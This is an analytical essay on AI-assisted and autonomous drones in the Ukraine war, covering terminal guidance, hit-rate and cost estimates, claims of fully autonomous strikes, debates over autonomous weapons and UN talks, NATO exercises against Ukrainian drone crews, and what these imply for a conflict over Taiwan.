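Long-range drones navigate by comparing the view from their cameras with stored satellite and terrain data. The Lyutyi, which Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries, also depends on extensive planning by staff. A route can have more than 1,000 waypoints, and one operator told CSIS that he received a 15- to 20-page minute-by-minute plan for each mission. He still flew most of the final approach by hand.

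### Terminal guidance and the jammer

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that a reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv in October 2026. The pilot picked out an old car driving along a dirt road, waited for a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone, a Lupynis made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, then flew itself to the car. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres.

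That distance matters because the portable jammers that protect vehicles cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A pilot can lock on from outside that radius, and after that the drone no longer needs its radio. Terminal guidance helps much less against a jammer that covers a whole sector, because the pilot needs the radio to fly the drone close enough to lock on. A fibre-optic drone avoids both kinds of jamming.

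Bondar's interviewees said that guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only if the starting point is 20%. From 10%, it would be at least sevenfold. She also reports that skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so their success rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives the same 30–50% without guidance and around 80% with it. RUSI's estimate that 20–40% of FPVs reach their target falls between the two unguided ranges.

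The sources roughly agree on how well guided drones perform but disagree about ordinary ones. All of the figures for guided drones seem to originate with people who use or sell the technology, and none comes from a controlled trial. The figures may also leave out drones lost before the pilot could lock on. If a third of the drones launched were lost that way, a 75% success rate after lock-on would be a 50% success rate per drone launched.

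Even so, guidance is probably worth the money. Suppose an ordinary FPV costs $400 and the guidance module adds $100, the top of the $50 to $100 range that The Fourth Law gave CSIS. The cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by its chance of hitting:

| Hit rate without guidance | Cost per hit | Guided, 75% hit | Guided, 50% hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (ordinary pilot) | $2,667 | $667 | $1,000 |
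| 30% (middle of RUSI's range) | $1,333 | $667 | $1,000 |
| 40% (skilled pilot) | $1,000 | $667 | $1,000 |

At these prices, guidance pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a quarter. Weaker pilots get most of the benefit, and a very good one might gain nothing. The calculation leaves out the cost of the crew and the camera drone. It also treats all hits as equal, even though the software of early 2025 could usually hit a tank but not a chosen weak spot on it.

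If AI guidance made half of Ukraine's drones three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stayed the same, the army's total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Breaking Defense (2025) exaggerated the effect when it concluded that killing power would increase twelvefold, based on Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It is also unclear whether Ukraine reached that target. "Dozens of units" could mean anything from a few thousand drones to hundreds of thousands.

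### What the software gets wrong

Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. Bondar lists decoys among the main problems for target recognition, but also credits AI with identifying them. Both can be true if developers keep retraining the software, since a model trained on last month's decoys may still mistake a new one for a real target. The Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to recognise a new type of drone by its sound.

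Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the cameras that terminal guidance relies on, so it doesn't remove the advantage that attackers get from bad weather. The drones also carry weak computers, because nobody wants to put an expensive processor on a drone that will be destroyed on its first flight. Ukrainian firms therefore train small models for narrow tasks.

Misidentification is a more serious problem than a missed shot. ZIR, a Ukrainian system in the CSIS study, recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. This is useful to pilots because soldiers in this war do ride in civilian vehicles, but a pilot can't tell from the label who is inside. A wrong label may waste only a few seconds if a person has to confirm the target, but without that check it can lead to the deaths of civilians.

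### Has software chosen its own targets?

Russia's V2U, a small winged attack drone, is the best-documented candidate for a fully autonomous weapon. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026), Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system and had kept using it despite civilian casualties. Her findings a year earlier were considerably different. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones had also picked targets where no signal could reach them, and flew in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise one another.

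The missing radio parts are the strongest evidence, because a drone that cannot receive orders cannot be waiting for someone to approve its target. It could still be following instructions loaded before launch, such as an area to search or a type of vehicle to look for, but an autonomous weapon can have such limits. The argument that the drones chose their own targets depends on how they behaved, and most of those observations come from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons.

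The V2U was also rare. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites an estimate by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist who had inspected some of the drones, that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day in May 2025. That is equal to at most about 2% of the number of FPVs Russia was flying each day that January. Espreso describes the drone as still in testing, which fits Beskrestnov's view that Russia was training the software in combat.

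On the Ukrainian side, the main claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who spoke to *New Scientist*. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he said that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier. They had no link to their operators and were set to attack whatever they found. Crews later sent other drones to look, and concluded that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy says there is no video of the attack itself. His account is plausible, but it describes a single attack and rests on his word alone.

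The Hornet, whose guidance is partly automated, is harder to classify. Its hits on trucks far behind the front are good evidence that it can navigate and strike at that distance. But footage of a hit would look the same whether an operator or the software had picked the truck.

Headlines can also overstate the evidence. Мартищенко's 2026 report for Radio Svoboda is titled *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found, hit. Now without an operator"). A soldier quoted in it said that the AI spots targets a kilometre away that a person might not see, and marks them with a square. That range matches the average that Bondar gave in 2025, but the soldier was describing target recognition, which does not mean that the drone works without an operator.

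Coordination between drones has advanced more slowly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) distinguishes drones that recognise a target from swarms, which would have to divide up the work among themselves. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press still described Ukrainian teams of drones as small-scale. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a 2026 Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu argues that algorithms now dictate the pace of the war, but says that humans "remain central", though in some missions they only supervise or authorise. According to NPR, Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

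### The case for going further

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that a large enough technical lead "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but the measured gains are single-digit multiples. He also called his drones "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells. That describes the present product fairly, but his company has published plans for a drone that takes off, finds its target, bombs it and returns without a pilot.

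Sales talk aside, a serious argument for AI is that experienced pilots are hard to replace. With guidance software, a new operator can learn the basics in a day or less. Euromaidan Press reports that a pilot struggles to handle more than five drones at once, whereas software might control hundreds. If it did, cheap drones would no longer need a large force of skilled pilots, and there would be no control link to jam.

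Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who has founded companies that make drones for Ukraine, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would be the key to victory there. Palmer Luckey's company Anduril, a large American maker of autonomous weapons, similarly argues for letting one person direct many machines. Its record in Ukraine is a reason for caution. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

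The founders all stand to profit, though they could still be right. But most of the gains they can point to come from terminal guidance, which also works when a pilot chooses the target. Letting software choose the target helps further mainly where no link can reach the drone, or where there are far more drones than people to watch them.

### The case against

As jamming improves, drones that need no operator become more attractive, which worries critics. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, accepts that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. But in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), she says that hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years. She fears that commanders will give up human judgement about whether force is proportionate and whether civilians are present.

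Human Rights Watch has argued since at least 2015 that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible. A commander who could not foresee the attack may lack criminal intent, and suing the manufacturer is rarely practical. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to limit the rest. Such a ban would cover Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters, but not an FPV drone whose pilot has marked a tank.

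Keeping a person involved may offer less protection than it seems to. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that the "human in the loop" is an illusion, because operators come under pressure to defer to a faster machine. His warning is fair for a pilot who has two seconds to judge a square on a screen, but less convincing for a Delta analyst who can watch the same house for an hour.

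Ukraine argues that a country fighting a larger invader cannot wait for rules on autonomous weapons. It is short of soldiers, and Russia is already using the V2U. Hoskins has doubts, but agrees that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever it has. The defence ministry's rules nevertheless forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the ministry's rules may have little effect. Survival is a strong argument for terminal guidance, which saves pilots and drones and leaves the choice of target to a person. It is a weaker argument for a weapon that attacks anything it finds, particularly in towns where Ukrainians still live.

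### The UN talks

In August 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that autonomous weapons were already being deployed in Ukraine and called for treaty negotiations to begin that November (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

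The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate and blamed Russia and the United States above all. Before the conference, a Geneva advocacy group quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* had also named India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

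The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties, and in 2025 Ukraine moved to leave the landmine ban because Russia was not bound by it.

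## Would the same happen to other armies, or over Taiwan?

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thinks NATO would be making a mistake by trying to fight as Ukraine does. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025), he accepts that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses and that NATO badly needs defences against them. But he opposes buying masses of small attack drones in place of artillery, missiles and aircraft.

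He argues that Ukraine turned to drones largely because it was short of soldiers, shells and equipment. Many Ukrainian commanders still prize artillery and good anti-tank missiles when they can get them, because these respond faster and stop vehicles more reliably. An FPV drone's slowness matters less on a static front, where crews can wear the enemy down over weeks.

Russia also has the world's strongest counter-drone defences, including jammers, short-range air defence and netting. Bronk thinks small drones do so much damage partly because mines restrict the Russians' movement, while artillery and missiles force them to disperse. A NATO army that bought drones instead of shells would lose that help, and it would be using the form of attack that Russia has the most practice defending against.

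Bronk's last piece of evidence was that Ukraine's skill with drones had not won it the initiative, since it was still slowly losing ground in 2025. Events in 2026 have undermined this evidence more than his advice. Ukraine made advances that year, and Ukrainian sources cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO (Part Three)* say that in early 2026 Russia took twice as many casualties as before for each square mile it gained. But Russia still made a net gain in territory over the year, and Ukraine relied on crewed aircraft and armoured trucks as well as drones in Operation Vivaldi.

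### Can NATO win the air battle first?

Bronk would rather spend the money on breaking Russia's air defences, using cheap drones as decoys and jammers to help aircraft and missiles get through. Aircraft could then do much of the killing with guided bombs. Each bomb costs about $20,000 to $30,000, many times the cost of an FPV hit even before counting the aircraft, but can destroy a command post or a supply dump.

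NATO would first have to defeat Russia's dense air defences, and Bronk himself says that European air forces need urgent investment to do that. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* accepts that NATO would try to fight in its preferred way, but doubts that it could impose this on Russia. Until NATO did, its ground troops would face Russian drones with little more air cover than Ukraine's brigades have. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that those brigades expect the air to stay contested throughout a fight, and have learned to handle much of their own air defence.

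Air superiority may not clear drones from the air near the ground either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists "the fragmentation of the air domain" among the war's lasting trends. Jets can control the sky at 5,000 metres while small drones keep flying at treetop height, because there are too many drones for the jets to hunt. Aircraft can still bomb the drone crews and their supplies, as Ukraine's did near Lyman, but that took months. Bronk's argument holds only if NATO could do it much faster, which nobody has tried against Russia.

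In RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Jack Watling gives a different reason for not copying Ukraine automatically. He notes that NATO is preparing its first wave of troops to retake ground from Russia in 2028, whereas Ukraine is getting the most out of its third or fourth wave in a war of attrition, so the two forces would differ in both their soldiers and their tasks.

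### Three exercises against Ukrainian crews

Ukrainian drone crews have played the enemy in three large exercises since 2025 and beaten NATO units each time. *1635. dzień wojny. Ukraińcy rozbili Amerykanów w czasie manewrów* (Fiszer and Fiszer, 2026) points out that the losses were simulated and that umpires judged them by set criteria.

The Hedgehog 2025 exercise brought together more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries in Estonia that May. Ukrainian drone crews defeated a mechanised attack by several thousand of them, including British and Estonian soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises*. In the best-known result, about ten Ukrainians simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and made about 30 other strikes in half a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone operators crushed NATO troops during exercises*.

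Euromaidan Press' *Four Ukrainian combat veterans sent to NATO drills ended up teaching* describes how an Estonian reconnaissance drone team helped the ten find their targets, and how the attackers had parked armoured vehicles close together under bushes and trees. A Ukrainian platoon commander quoted in ArmyInform's *War doctrines are aging faster than non-warring countries can react* (2026) said that some infantry did not try to disperse because they didn't realise an approaching drone was a threat. Litnarovych's *NATO drills reveal drone warfare could eliminate two battalions in a day* reports that the organisers set out to overload the units but used fewer drones than troops face at the real front.

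A year later, 15 Ukrainians went to the Swedish island of Gotland for Aurora 26, an exercise with troops from Sweden and 11 other countries. The Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* describes three scenarios: an attack on an airfield, a mechanised assault and a special forces mission. Only six Ukrainians were in the field at a time. In the mechanised assault, they spotted Leopard 2 tanks and CV90 infantry fighting vehicles long before the vehicles reached the front line, and lost count of their kills after 30. The NATO side tried jamming, but the Ukrainians never needed the fibre-optic drones they had brought. This account comes from two of the pilots. Peacetime armies also usually have to limit their jamming to protect civilian signals, so Russian jammers would probably be harder to beat.

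The Combined Resolve 26-07 exercise, held at Hohenfels in Germany in April and May 2026, was the hardest on the NATO side. About 3,500 Americans took part, most of them from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division. Crews from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis regiment reinforced the opposing force based there. They spotted the dust from heavy vehicles within minutes and "destroyed" them so fast that controllers had to put the vehicles back into the exercise to keep it going.

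According to *Combined Resolve 26-07* (Δημητράτος, 2026), an article for a Greek defence news site, the brigade's commander reported 70% losses in the first 72 hours and more than 750 engagements over ten days. The loss rate then fell. Soldiers dispersed and hid better, used their radios less, and switched off their satellite link and the system that tracks friendly units. They also set up jammers that protected areas up to 2 km in radius. Halfway through the exercise, the Ukrainians changed sides and helped the Americans attack.

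### What a simulated hit is worth

An observer at Combined Resolve could count a hit once a drone hovered over a vehicle or came close to it, according to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*. That rule probably inflated the losses. Real drones often fail to explode, and experts told Burke (2026), in *August in Ukraine*, that a modern tank can take 10 to 20 FPV hits before it is out of action. The exercises are much better evidence about detection, because the crews really did have to find the vehicles, even though an observer decided whether they were hit.

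The setting also helped the drones. The Hohenfels training area measures 14 by 27 km, so almost all of it would fit inside a Ukrainian kill zone. There were no depots or supply roads 50 km behind the drone crews for the brigade to attack, and participants do not describe any air campaign against the crews before the ground troops moved. Bronk's argument depends on such a campaign, so the exercises did not test it, but they suggest what would happen to an armoured brigade that had to move before the air force was ready.

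James Andreasen, who coordinated the Ukrainians' participation from Kyiv, had expected the Americans to lose and hoped that this would shock the US Army into changing. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* (Andreasen, 2026), he complains that senior officers dismiss Ukraine's experience by saying that American forces would manoeuvre. He argues that an army that makes this claim has to demonstrate it, and that the brigade at Hohenfels could not, even though the organisers had put artificial limits on the Ukrainians. He attributes the result mainly to the Ukrainian crews sharing one picture of the battlefield and talking directly to each other, rather than to the drones themselves.

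Captain Allan Watson, who commanded a company in the brigade, describes the exercise differently in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. Drones were already overhead when his Bradley fighting vehicles came through the only gate into the training area. His company lacked the counter-drone equipment it wanted, but within hours it had adapted by hiding vehicles in heavy trees and driving through steep gullies instead of along the trails the Ukrainians were watching. It still lost Bradleys and tanks, but Watson concludes that armour kept his soldiers mobile and protected, and that the skies cleared of drones when the company went after the drone crews.

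Watson's account is good evidence that a unit can learn quickly. It is weaker evidence that armour can attack through drones, because his company defended for the first five days and attacked on the sixth, about when the Ukrainians joined its side. *Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (Axe, 2026) describes something similar in real combat, where Ukraine's own drones escorted the armour. Andreasen and Watson both have an interest in how readers see the exercise, but their accounts are compatible. The brigade was easy to find, it improved, and it needed its own drones.

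### What the armies did next

The Pentagon accepted the need for cheap drones before it could supply them in large numbers. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to counter China. It had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* loosened the rules for buying small drones and called for every Army squad to have expendable ones by the end of September 2026.

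The Army probably missed that target. According to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026), an Army official said in mid-September that one-way attack drones were reaching units down to the level of the company, which contains several squads. The Army's training unit in Germany had 1,900 drones, about as many as Ukraine used every seven hours in 2025. The official said the Army had still not decided how to organise its ground forces for drone warfare. Two of the leaders who had pushed hardest for drones, General Randy George and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, had also left.

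Training has moved faster. In May, Sampson (2026) reported in *As US eyes smaller military footprint in Europe, new unit trains* that the Army had set up a drone-warfare unit in Germany. Singsit (2026) reports in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* that the Army held a live-fire demonstration there in November, combining drones and ground robots with existing missiles. Defence against drones is still a weak point. American systems work individually but don't share what they detect, according to another article in Small Wars Journal, about the counter-drone exercise Operation Clear Horizon.

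Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the army's fighting power, with 20% from crewed vehicles and aircraft, 40% from reusable drones and 40% from "consumables". The consumables include ordinary shells and missiles, so the plan is closer to Bronk's position than to the army of 80% drones that people often take it to mean. The German brigade in Lithuania also trained with drones alongside artillery, attack helicopters and heavy armour in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *NATO forces near Belarus border adopt Ukrainian anti-drone tactics*. General Pierre Schill, the head of the French army, was more sceptical in 2024, calling the small drone's freedom over the battlefield a "snapshot in time" that better defences would end.

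Some Russian writers go further than most Western ones. In a 2025 article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, translated as "Digital War: A New Reality", Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov argued, much as Zaluzhnyi had, that troops could no longer gather unseen. They concluded that armies would first have to fight for superiority in drones. Russia's defence ministry announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in December 2024, and the branch's deputy head said in November 2025 that it had been formed. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* reports that more than 4,500 Russian schools plan to teach drone production and piloting by 2030. In practice, though, Russia has added drones to its artillery and glide bombs rather than replacing them.

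China's military expected something like this before 2022. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese researchers have since studied the communications that Ukraine relies on. In November 2025 a team from Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology published, in a Chinese engineering journal, a simulation of how to jam Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan. They estimated that it would take at least 935 airborne jammers, or about 2,000 cheaper, weaker ones. The simulation shows that some Chinese researchers see the links between drones and their operators as a target, though it is not a war plan.

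### The "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told *The Washington Post* in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones in the air, on the water and under it would attack the invasion fleet for a month, mainly to buy time for the rest of the US force to get ready. AEI's *The Future of War* notes that the United States and its Pacific allies also have large stocks of advanced weapons that Ukraine never received.

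| | Donbas | Taiwan Strait |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Most targets within about 25 km of the front | At least 130 km of open water |
| Main targets | Soldiers, trucks, single vehicles | Large ships, then troops on beaches |
| Weather | Fog, rain and snow | Also typhoons and strong winter winds |
| Payload | A few kilograms is often enough | Much larger charges, or many hits |
| Bases | Cellars and tree lines | Taiwan, under missile attack; Guam, about 2,700 km away |
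| Resupply | By road and rail from NATO countries | By sea or air, possibly through a blockade |

Drones would have less time to attack a fleet on its way to Taiwan than they have to attack infantry in Donbas, who may spend weeks within reach. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 20 km, roughly the depth of a kill zone in Ukraine, in about 45 minutes. The Shvidun, a Ukrainian drone with a range of 50 miles (80 km) according to the Jamestown Foundation, would give defenders on the coast nearly three hours to attack the same ship. The fleet would be much more exposed once it stopped to unload, because even ordinary FPVs could then hit landing craft and men on the beach.

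Payload is a bigger problem. A charge that disables a truck will do little to a ship of several thousand tonnes, although it might damage a radar. Naval drones carry far more, and Ukraine used them to sink the Russian landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* in February 2024. CEPA's *Ukraine and the Future of War* concludes that cheap systems can now deny an enemy the use of the sea. This conclusion is reasonable for the Black Sea, where Turkey's closure of the straits kept Russia from sending more warships. Off Taiwan, China would have a much larger fleet, with escorts and aircraft close to home. Naval drones steered by satellite would also depend on the kind of link that the Chinese researchers studied.

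Taiwan would have to fight largely with what it had on the first day, whereas Ukraine has been able to replace its losses every month. In 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones by 2027, which would last about a week at Ukraine's rate of use. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, since an invasion fleet offers far fewer targets than a 1,200 km front. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 CNAS report by Stacie Pettyjohn and two colleagues, argued that the United States would need drones with longer ranges than most of those used in Ukraine. Short-range drones would be useful mainly if they were already on the island.

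Michael Horowitz's point about price applies best to Taiwan, since cheap guided weapons would let it threaten many more targets even without a static front. Constant surveillance would also make it hard for China to hide an invasion fleet, or for Taiwan to hide a missile battery for long. Ukraine's habit of changing its drones within weeks as jamming changes would be just as valuable. The hit rates and casualty shares from Donbas would not apply to a crossing of the Taiwan Strait. If Chinese troops got ashore and the front settled, the fighting could resemble Ukraine much more closely, and China would have the larger drone industry.

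### A check from the war with Iran

Since 28 February 2026, Iran has attacked US forces in the Middle East with ballistic missiles, Shahed one-way attack drones and explosive quadcopters. Burke cites satellite images showing that American bases were extensively damaged even though the United States has far more air power in the region than either side has over Ukraine. The US military got help from Ukraine and used counter-drone tools that had worked there, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*.

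The attacks support the reply to Bronk, because a strong air force did not stop them. But they provide little evidence about manoeuvre, because the bases were fixed targets and no army was trying to advance under the drones. Bronk's example is Israel's air campaign against Iran in 2025. Although Iran had hundreds of thousands of drones, Israeli aircraft still did it great damage, with small drones helping to open the way for them.
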